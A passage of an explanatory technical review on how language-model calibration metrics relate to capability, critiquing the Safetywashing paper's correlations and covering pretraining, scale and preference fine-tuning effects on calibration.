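For the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with general capability is at least 63%, so the score must follow capability fairly closely. For RMS calibration error, the formula allows a correlation anywhere from −38% to 71%. The true figure is probably nearer the middle of that range, but it can't be determined from the published correlation with accuracy. The range for the base models is narrower, from −34% to 39%.

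### What changed with other questions and with temperature scaling

Ren and colleagues repeated the language-model tests on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and MedQA, which uses medical exam questions. They also recalculated every correlation after temperature scaling. The appendix gives the results.

| Test | Models | Brier score | Brier score, scaled | RMS error | RMS error, scaled |
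|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Chat | 95.5% | 99.9% | 20.1% | −8.2% |
| MMLU | Base | 98.6% | 98.5% | 2.5% | −35.9% |
| PIQA | Chat | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% | −7.0% |
| PIQA | Base | 98.1% | 98.6% | 31.9% | −11.1% |
| MedQA | Chat | 83.4% | 96.7% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| MedQA | Base | 98.7% | 99.7% | 41.2% | 12.4% |

The paper reports that its results "did not change significantly" with the dataset or with temperature tuning. This describes the Brier score well, since its correlation with accuracy was above 95% in 11 of the 12 cases, but it is a poor description of RMS calibration error, whose correlations range from −35.9% to 47.9%. The two MMLU correlations for RMS calibration error in the main text are the lowest of the six before temperature scaling, and two of the other four are above 40%, the paper's limit for a low correlation.

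Temperature scaling lowered the RMS correlation in all six cases, from an average of 30% to an average of −3%. This is probably because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the more accurate models seem to have had smaller gaps on these tests. Once scaling had closed most of the gaps, the remaining error had little to do with accuracy, or was slightly worse in the more accurate models. The scaled error is therefore a cleaner measure for comparing models, but it describes the models after scaling, not as people use them.

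### What a low correlation can establish

The argument for RMS calibration error rests on its low correlation with capability among a few dozen models. That correlation is not enough to show that the measure is separate from capability, or that it is therefore a better target for safety work.

With only 26 models, chance alone can change a rank correlation a lot. The usual 95% interval around the chat models' correlation of 0.20 is roughly −0.2 to 0.55, and the base models' interval is about −0.36 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.55 would be substantial, not far below the average correlation between two capability tests. On PIQA, the chat models' interval is about 0.1 to 0.73, which excludes zero. The interval for the Brier score on MMLU is about 0.90 to 0.98, well above all of these. The data therefore support the conclusion that the Brier score follows accuracy far more closely than RMS calibration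 error does. They give much weaker support to the claim that RMS calibration error doesn't follow accuracy.

These intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the models were unrelated. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, and three more are sizes of Llama 2. Models in a family share training data and methods, so they tend to share quirks of calibration. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. To account for similarities within families, they calculated their intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models.

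A correlation can depend as much on which models are compared as on how many. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. The paper reports each model's specificity, the share of harmless records it correctly called harmless. Specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU accuracy among the first nine models, but 0.16 with 20 models.

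Wang and colleagues similarly saw a correlation between two safety scores nearly vanish when they included more models. In seven models, specificity on R-Judge seemed to trade off against safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and leaving out a single developer's models changed it to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

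Ren and colleagues had more models than this, so their figures should be steadier. But the audit is still a reason to distrust any single correlation of this kind, low or high, until someone repeats it on different models. The models in *Safetywashing* all date from 2024 or earlier, and all were openly available because the researchers couldn't easily get token probabilities from closed models.

Measurement noise is a further problem because it pulls correlations towards zero. A standard approximation is

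observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the share of the variation between models that would reappear if researchers measured them again. Suppose accuracy is perfectly reliable and calibration error has a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.6 would then show up as 0.42. To show up as 0.2, it would need a calibration error with a reliability of only 0.11. Sampling noise is unlikely to be that bad on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. The larger worry is that reasonable ways of measuring calibration disagree with each other. Kim and Kang, for example, found that changing the text in front of an answer could reverse which kind of confidence looked better calibrated.

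It is also unclear what counts as a low correlation. Ren and colleagues use the word for sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, which has a correlation of −66.8%, meaning that the more capable chat models were clearly more sycophantic. Such a score is hard to use for safetywashing because a developer can't improve it just by building a stronger model, but it isn't independent of capability. An independent measure should have a correlation near zero, and the base models' −35.9% on MMLU after temperature scaling is not obviously near zero.

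### Whether the measure is any good

A zero correlation with capability wouldn't show that a measure is useful. For example, a safety score assigned to models at random would have no link to capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reveal anything about a benchmark's quality.

In the R-Judge audit, specificity has the weakest link to MMLU of any R-Judge measure, but a model could get a perfect specificity score by calling every record harmless. Balanced accuracy (the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records) and F1 (the benchmark's headline score) also take account of the unsafe records, and they follow MMLU much more closely, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.76. How far R-Judge appears to depend on capability therefore varies greatly with the score used, even though all three are calculated from the same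 answers. Similarly, calibration error has a weaker link to capability than the Brier score does, but it ignores resolution, which is useful to measure.

(F1 isn't safe from such tricks. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, more than five of the 21 real models in the audit.)

In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out a fuller, two-part test for whether a measure captures a separate trait. The measure should correlate weakly with measures of other traits and strongly with other measures of the same trait. Ren and colleagues apply only the first part to calibration. For the second, they would need to check whether models with low RMS calibration error on MMLU also have low errors on PIQA and MedQA, and whether the ranking holds under a different method of reading confidence. Their tables don't include these comparisons. If the rankings differed, RMS calibration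 error would be measuring something about each test instead of a general property of the model.

This is a real possibility, because many safety benchmarks fail the same check. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept they are supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal, and found that benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Some ranked models more like benchmarks that shared their format, such as multiple choice, than like benchmarks that shared their concept. A safety benchmark may therefore correlate weakly with capability partly because researchers haven't agreed on what it should measure.

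High correlations with capability have held up better than low ones, so it's easier to show that a safety score mostly measures capability than to show that it doesn't. Ren and colleagues studied BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and found that scores on the questions that give enough information to work out the answer had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues tested other models and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

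A low correlation with capability may not last. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of language questions people wrote to elicit wrong answers from the models of the time, may once have measured something separate from capability. By 2024, its correlation with the capabilities score was 81.5% among chat models. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to recheck these correlations as training methods change.

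### Opposite trends among image classifiers

Guo and colleagues' 2017 comparison of LeNet and a ResNet suggested that stronger image classifiers tend to be worse calibrated. Galil and colleagues tested this on 523 ImageNet classifiers. Across the whole set, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was close to zero, so there was no general trend in either direction. Ren and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, 15.2%, with far fewer models.

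The average hides strong trends within some families of models. The table gives rank correlations for several of these families. As in *Safetywashing*, a positive correlation means the more accurate models in the family did better on the measure.

| Family | Models | Accuracy and ECE | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | −0.28 |
| ViT | 31 | −0.17 | 0.84 |
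| XCiT | 28 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| RegNetX | 12 | −0.96 | 0.20 |
| DLA | 10 | −0.90 | 0.64 |
| VGG | 8 | −0.98 | 0.81 |

In the full list of 43 groups, more accurate models had lower ECE in 22 and higher ECE in 20, and one group had a correlation of exactly zero. These opposite trends nearly cancel out when all the models are pooled.

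Galil and colleagues write that each family tends to have a strong correlation with ECE in one direction or the other. Many do, but the three largest have correlations between −0.17 and −0.29. Three of the groups with perfect correlations have only four models, and in a group that small, a perfect correlation in either direction occurs by chance one time in 12. However, chance can't plausibly explain the correlations of −0.98 among 12 RegNetY models or 0.89 among 28 XCiT models.

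Training methods can change the trend even when the model design stays the same. In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. More accurate XCiT models were better calibrated when trained in the ordinary way, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.09 among distilled XCiT models. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.68 without distillation and 0.60 with it.

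Newer designs also show that high accuracy doesn't require poor calibration. Some vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, did better than every other kind of classifier on both ECE and AUROC. The best calibrated ViT had an ECE of 0.54 points. Other ViTs, trained with different recipes, did not have this advantage, and Galil and colleagues could not identify what made the difference. Guo and colleagues' finding held for the models they compared, but it depended on how people built and trained classifiers at the time.

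The family trends matter for safetywashing because a developer usually compares its new model with its own previous one. A developer that trained a larger XCiT model would probably see ECE fall without doing any work on calibration, and could report the drop as a safety improvement. ECE would probably rise in a larger RegNetY model, so keeping it level would be an achievement. A developer that relied on the near-zero correlation across all 523 classifiers would expect neither change.

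AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy across all the classifiers. Models with better AUROC generally had lower ECE, which measures calibration error. The correlation between the two metrics was −0.44 overall and −0.74 among ResNets. But among ordinary XCiT models it was 0.76, so the models with better AUROC tended to have worse calibration.

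### Language models with fixed and flexible confidence

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares smooth ECE, a measure of calibration error, with accuracy across many language models, treating answers with the same meaning as the same answer. Calibration error had no correlation with accuracy where the paper's theory predicts good calibration. It also had little correlation where models were underconfident, except that it tended to shrink as accuracy approached 100%.

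Where models were overconfident, the paper reports little correlation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what the error's upper limit produces. That limit is 1 minus accuracy, so it falls as accuracy rises. This is better evidence that calibration is a separate property than a single correlation is, because it accounts for the arithmetic link between accuracy and calibration error.

ECE can be tied very strongly to accuracy when a model's confidence barely changes with difficulty. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines the confidence stated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each correlation below compares one model's results on easier and harder problems, rather than different models. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1, so ECE was higher whenever accuracy was lower. For Claude, the best of the group on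 this measure, it was −0.69. The paper attributes the pattern to overconfidence. A model that gave 90% confidence to every answer would produce a correlation of exactly −1 on any tests where its accuracy was below 90%.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* treats a near-zero correlation between accuracy and ECE as the sign of a well-calibrated model. That is a reasonable sign but not proof, because a model that was 20 points overconfident on every test would also show no correlation. The near-perfect correlations do show that these models' stated confidence didn't fall nearly enough when the questions got harder.

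### Humanity's Last Exam

This effect is easiest to see on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to biology. The Center for AI Safety, where several members of the *Safetywashing* team worked, created the test with Scale AI and released it in January 2025. Scale Labs runs the leaderboard and ranks models by accuracy. It also asks models to state their confidence and calculates their RMS calibration error, the measure Ren and colleagues recommend.

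The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for eight models as of February 18, 2026. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. Since the error is at least as large as average confidence minus accuracy, a model's average confidence can't be higher than this sum.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
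|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 points | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 points | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 points | 84% |

Across the eight models, calibration error clearly falls as accuracy rises. With the error reversed so that higher is better, as in *Safetywashing*, the rank correlation is 0.81, about the same as TruthfulQA's correlation with capability and four times the 0.201 correlation for chat models on MMLU. Eight models are too few for a precise correlation (the interval is about 0.25 to 0.96), but the error also falls at a regular rate, by 0.9 points for each extra point of accuracy in a straight-line fit. The drop would be exactly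 1 point if all the models had the same fixed confidence.

The last column supports the same explanation. The sum equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin. Otherwise, the average is somewhat lower than the sum. The sums lie between 80% and 96% and don't rise steadily with accuracy. Nova Pro was right 4% of the time and GPT-5 Pro 32% of the time, but their sums are only three points apart. The simplest reading is that all eight models stated high confidence regardless of how much they knew, and the stronger models' accuracy came closer to matching it.

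Some of the error may come from the test itself. According to the same article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A faulty answer key marks some confident, correct answers as wrong, which lowers a model's accuracy and raises its calibration error, with the largest effect on models that give the most correct answers.

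RMS calibration error can therefore be used for safetywashing on this test, even though Ren and colleagues proposed it as the safer choice. A company that moved from a model like GLM 4.5 to one like Gemini 3.1 Pro could announce a 29-point cut in calibration error, although the figures give no evidence that the new model would be any more cautious when it didn't know the answer. The result on MMLU was probably different because that test is much easier and because the confidence came from token probabilities, which may rise and fall with accuracy more than stated percentages do.

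Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in calibration error on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6's error was four points smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though its accuracy was 11.5 points lower, which should have made its error larger. Claude's average confidence can't have been above 80%, while Gemini's could have been as high as 96%. If both models were about as confident as their errors allow, Claude was about 15 points less confident than Gemini, and their errors differ by only four points because Gemini's higher accuracy offset the rest of that gap.

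## How pretraining and scale change calibration

Pretraining gives a language model most of its knowledge before developers tune it to follow instructions. The model processes a large collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its log loss, also called cross-entropy, on the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining doesn't measure calibration, but a model with low loss should also be well calibrated, and recent base models are well calibrated on short answers. It is much less clear whether larger base models are better calibrated than smaller ones.

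### Why a low loss should bring calibration

Suppose a model often gives its likeliest next token a probability of 70%, but that token is correct only 60% of the time. If we count each case only as right or wrong, the average loss is 0.696. It would fall to 0.673 if the model gave 60% instead. The model could make this improvement without learning anything new about language, so if the gain is still available, training has not finished.

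Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no outcomes. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its probabilities, such as "change every 70% to 60%", would lower its loss. If events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, any other forecast has a higher expected loss, because the log loss is strictly proper. If they happen 60% of the time, changing the forecast to 60% lowers the loss.

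The loss can still be far from the best possible. A forecaster who gives the average frequency of rain every day can't improve by relabelling her forecasts, but she could improve a lot by looking at the sky. The argument therefore explains how a small, inaccurate model can be well calibrated.

Real networks can't make every conceivable adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues also consider only adjustments that change smoothly with the model's confidence. They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which needs no bins and equals 10 points for a model that is 10 points overconfident on everything. For the log loss, their result implies

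smooth calibration error ≤ √(gain / 2),

where the gain is the largest reduction in loss that a smooth adjustment could still bring. In the example, the gain is 0.023, so the error can't exceed 10.6 points, and it is in fact 10.

The formula also shows that the pressure to improve calibration weakens as the model nears perfect calibration. With a gap of 2 points instead of 10, the model could lower its loss by only 0.0008. To guarantee an error of at most 1 point, the possible reduction in loss would have to be no more than 0.0002. Training should therefore remove large calibration errors but may leave small ones.

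### When minimising the loss isn't enough

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, can minimise the same loss and still be badly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. Values are spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the first class and from −1 to 3 in the second. A case between −1 and 1 is therefore equally likely to belong to either class, and a case above 1 certainly belongs to the second. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best one puts the probability of the second class at about 80% just below 1, where the true probability is 50%, and at about 82% just above 1, where it is 100%.

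Adjusting logistic regression's probabilities can lower the loss, but the model can't make that adjustment itself. A deep network usually can, because a few extra layers can represent it. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained deep network to have made such adjustments already. They describe this step as a heuristic and don't prove that ordinary training always finds the adjustment.

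The loss also has to be low on new data, not just the training examples. Image classifiers like those Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were trained on small sets of pictures, going through them many times until they labelled nearly all of them correctly. Confidence close to 100% was justified on those pictures but not on new ones, where the loss could rise even while accuracy improved. Temperature scaling removed most of the ResNet's calibration error by changing a single number, so a very easy improvement was still available after training.

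Language models usually avoid this problem. Their training sets are so large that many models see most passages only once, so the loss on training text is a good guide to the loss on new text. Developers also stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* points out, whereas people who train classifiers often care only about the error rate.

This also helps explain why calibration hasn't steadily improved or worsened as image classifiers have grown. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the much larger ones of 2017 were not, and the newest, trained on huge datasets, often are again. The amount of data relative to the network's size seems to matter more than size alone.

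### Calibrated models still make mistakes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to explain why pretraining leads to false statements. It considers all the responses to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Suppose these make up 80% of what the model generates but only 70% of real text, and we multiply their probabilities by a number s, then rescale all probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the loss rises at a rate of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 as s increases, so making s slightly smaller lowers the loss. Training can keep lowering the loss this way until the two shares match.

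The difference between the shares is a much weaker test than ECE, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses a single threshold. A model that gave every possible response the same probability would pass without having learned any language. The test also describes the text a model generates, not how often its answers are right at each confidence level. The argument supports the idea that pretraining pushes models toward calibration, but it doesn't show that ECE will be low on any particular set of questions.

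Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. We can estimate how many of these facts never appear in the training text from the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model that is calibrated in their sense to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

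A base model could be perfectly calibrated while making factual errors. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and the date it produces will almost always be wrong, which matches its low confidence. The harm comes from text that presents the date as a fact without showing the reader that probability.

Kalai and colleagues' result also means that a model that never makes false statements must fail their calibration test. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. Most people would prefer this system to a base model on factual questions, so good calibration in this sense isn't always desirable.

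### From single tokens to whole answers

The loss argument applies most directly to multiple-choice questions, where one token such as "B" is the whole answer. A plot from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that the pretrained model is well calibrated on such questions. The argument is harder to apply to open questions because the same answer can take many forms. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each string has its own probability.

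In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple add up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning. A model's confidence is then the total probability of its most likely meaning. If this confidence is 70% on a set of questions but the answer is right only 60% of the time, training could lower the loss by making every wording of the most likely answer a little less probable.

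Making all the "Paris" answers less likely is difficult because the model writes one token at a time. It has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before it has written anything that identifies the answer. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated over meanings when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

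They prove one link in this chain, that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would improve it. For the other links, they prove weaker statements and assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. The evidence for the whole mechanism is therefore largely experimental.

The researchers tested more than 25 base models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, including recent open releases such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (primary-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence.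 They counted the model as right if the most common answer was right.

When base models answered directly, in a few words or one sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. On the competition problems, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had smooth ECEs between 1.7 and 3.1 points. The researchers found that even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. High accuracy can't account for these results, because the researchers measured calibration error rather than a Brier score. Many of these models were also far from accurate on the harder questions.

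### Where the prediction fails

Asking a base model to reason before answering made its calibration much worse on mathematics. Smooth ECE rose to between 20 and 23 points for the same three Qwen3 models on the competition problems. This fits the theory, because a model that needs several steps to reach an answer can't predict it from the question alone, which is also why reasoning helps.

The models tended to be underconfident. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% and the calibration error is about 40 points. The error affects people who take the most common answer from many attempts. Someone who sees only one attempt would get a right answer 60% of the time, which matches the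 stated confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation more directly on GSM8K with five sizes of Qwen2.5. They gave each base model a small set of extra trainable weights, called an adapter, and trained it to predict the model's final answers directly from the questions. They measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers. Three answering styles gave 15 comparisons. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the adapter predicted its answers well. The adapter's errors were large in the cases with reasoning, and when the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had to answer in full sentences. Size can therefore matter when a model is too small to predict its own answer. However, 15 results from one model family on one dataset are modest support for a general theory.

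The prediction also depends on the questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, although they didn't test this. If most of the text on a subject repeats a myth, a model that predicts the text well will assign the myth a high probability. Preference fine-tuning is another exception, since it replaces the log loss with a different objective.

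Calibration may worsen over long passages even without either of these problems. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's loss on human text with its entropy, which is its expected loss on text it generates itself. The two should be equal, much as in the measure that Sumler and colleagues proposed for classifiers. The paper discusses 2020 work which found that they matched near the start of a passage, but that entropy rose as the generated text grew longer. In pretraining, the preceding text always comes from people, but in use more and more of it comes from the model, including its errors. Good calibration on one-sentence answers therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration over several pages.

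### The conflicting evidence on size

According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), Zhu and colleagues (2023) and Plaut and colleagues (2025) found that larger base models can be better calibrated in their next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. An improvement in the Brier score alone wouldn't establish this, so the evidence has to come from ECE, RMS calibration error or a similar measure.

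Across many base models, however, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 2.5% between accuracy and RMS calibration error on MMLU. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared many models and found no correlation for base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ren and colleagues found much higher correlations for base models on PIQA and MedQA, where more accurate models tended to have lower calibration errors. Accuracy is also an imperfect substitute for size, since a small recent model can be more accurate than a large old one.

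Differences between model families could hide a real trend. In this invented example, each family's calibration error falls by 4 points as its models improve.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 40% | 6 points |
| Family A, medium | 50% | 4 points |
| Family A, large | 60% | 2 points |
| Family B, small | 65% | 8 points |
| Family B, medium | 75% | 6 points |
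| Family B, large | 85% | 4 points |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration error is only 0.03. Within each family, calibration error falls as accuracy rises, but Family B is more accurate and starts with a higher calibration error, so the trend cancels out when the families are combined.

The Qwen3 results are a partial check because they come from one family. Averaged over the two direct answering styles, the error on the competition problems was about 1.8 points for the 4-billion model, 2.4 for the 8-billion model and 2.7 for the 14-billion model. Calibration didn't improve with size, and mixing families can't explain that here. But these are only three models on one set of questions, and they don't show whether mixing families obscured a trend in Ren and colleagues' data.

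Question format is another possible explanation. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to connect each letter with an option, which small models may do poorly. If larger models do this better, their calibration could improve on multiple-choice tests but not on open questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that answering in a phrase or a full sentence made little difference, but they used only open questions and always gave five examples. A proper test would put the same questions to the same models in both formats, with and without examples.

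Wording can change a model's confidence. Kim and Kang showed this for the text that precedes an answer, and *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied rewordings of the question itself. It compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases, using 1,000 questions from each of two sets. Using paraphrases gave a more useful measure of uncertainty. But the paper uses "calibration" to mean AUROC, so its results don't show that rewording lowers ECE, or that it affects small models more than large ones.

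The simplest explanation for the recent results is that the remaining errors are too small to show a trend. If 10,000 answers are spread evenly over 20 bins, each bin has 500, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 1.8 points at 50% accuracy. Smoothing reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

Estimating confidence from 50 answers per question adds error. Suppose a model is exactly split between two answers, one of them right. By chance, one answer will usually appear more often in the sample, and the more common answer's share will average 55.6%. Its real probability is still 50%, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by almost 6 points on such questions. Differences of about a point between the Qwen3 models therefore mean little. Repeating the measurements with new questions and many more answers per question would show how much of the remaining error is real.

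This explanation would also reconcile the older studies with the newer ones. Calibration could improve with size while models still make large errors, then level off once most of the easy improvements have been made. The explanation fits the theory and the Qwen3 figures, but it remains a hypothesis until someone measures calibration across a full range of sizes within one family, using the same questions and the same kind of confidence.

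If the calibration of base models does level off in this way, their Brier scores would keep improving as they grow, but almost none of the improvement would come from better calibration. A gap of 2.5 points between confidence and accuracy in every group of answers adds only 0.0006 to the top-label Brier score.

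## How preference fine-tuning changes calibration

Preference fine-tuning usually makes a language model overconfident, even when its accuracy stays the same or improves, because it raises the probability of the preferred answer whether or not that answer is more likely to be right. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, seems to harm calibration less. Results are mixed for reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check.

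### How much calibration gets worse

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the model's calibration before and after RLHF on part of MMLU. The base model was well calibrated and the tuned model was much less so. Yet their average accuracy on the multiple-choice sections of exams written for people was almost the same, at 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the tuned model. Scores on some individual exams changed more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT maths.

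Ren and colleagues also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with RMS calibration error on MMLU "increasing by 11.5% on average". They don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the base models' average error was 10 points, the chat models' would be 21.5 points if they mean percentage points and about 11 if they mean a relative increase. They compared the averages of 26 chat models and 27 base models, so part of the difference could come from which models were in each group.

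Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense avoided that problem in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by testing base and tuned versions of the same six open models on MMLU. They measured confidence by the token probabilities of the answer letters. The figures for the tuned models come from runs with the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies.

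| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier score, base | Brier score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points | 0.171 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points | 0.114 | 0.143 |
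| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points | 0.197 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points | 0.142 | 0.245 |

All six tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated than their base models. On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 points and ECE rose from 6.2 to 22.0. The paper calls the ECE change a 15.8% increase, but its figures show a rise of 15.8 percentage points. If Ren and colleagues also used the percent sign for percentage points, their 11.5% is a similar result. Without the chat template, the tuned models' ECE was still 13.1 points higher than the base models', so most of the rise came from the tuning itself.

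The larger model in each family lost less calibration, but largely because it was more accurate. Overconfidence alone can't raise top-label ECE above 100% minus accuracy. The tuned Llama models reached 54% and 53% of that limit, the Qwen3 models 89% and 82%, and the Gemma 3 models about 100% and 96%. Gemma 3 4B must have given almost every answer a confidence close to 100%, although it got 42% of them wrong. (The paper describes using the probabilities of all four options, but an average over four options couldn't produce a Brier score of 0.416 at that accuracy, so these are probably top-label figures.)

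The test seems to have used only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because 15 of the 18 accuracies in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, random noise could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 5 points, so the base models may be better calibrated than they appear in the table. Rises of 20 or 36 points are too large to be noise, but the 5-point rise for Llama 3.1 70B is much less certain.

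A tuned model can still be well calibrated on some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. In one group of answers, GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% and was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave similar probabilities. GPT-4 was overconfident by only 3 points, but this result covers just one group of answers, and without the base model's results there is no way to tell whether RLHF increased the overconfidence.

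### When the Brier score improves and calibration gets worse

Suppose tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% and its confidence in every answer from 60% to 90%. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 15 points, but its top-label Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.21. The refinement term falls from 0.24 to 0.1875 because the model is more accurate, and the 15-point gap adds only 0.0225.

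A developer could therefore report that the same training improved or worsened calibration, depending on which score they chose. The Brier score would not get worse until the model's confidence reached about 98%, 23 points above its accuracy.

The six open models had smaller accuracy gains than this, from about 68% to 73% on average, and a larger average calibration gap. Both scores got worse for all six. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence, an accuracy gain of that size offsets a calibration gap of about 14 points, but the average ECE after tuning was 22 points.

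### How rewards sharpen a model's probabilities

RLHF gives each response a number called a reward and trains the model to earn more of it. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty, which is a constant β multiplied by a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model starts with a probability of p₀ for A. Training looks for the new probability p that maximises

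p × reward(A) + (1 − p) × reward(B) − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total, which gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((reward(A) − reward(B))/β).

With more than two answers, the solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution by training the model on people's choices between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model.

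The table shows the results for two sizes of reward gap, after dividing the gap by β.

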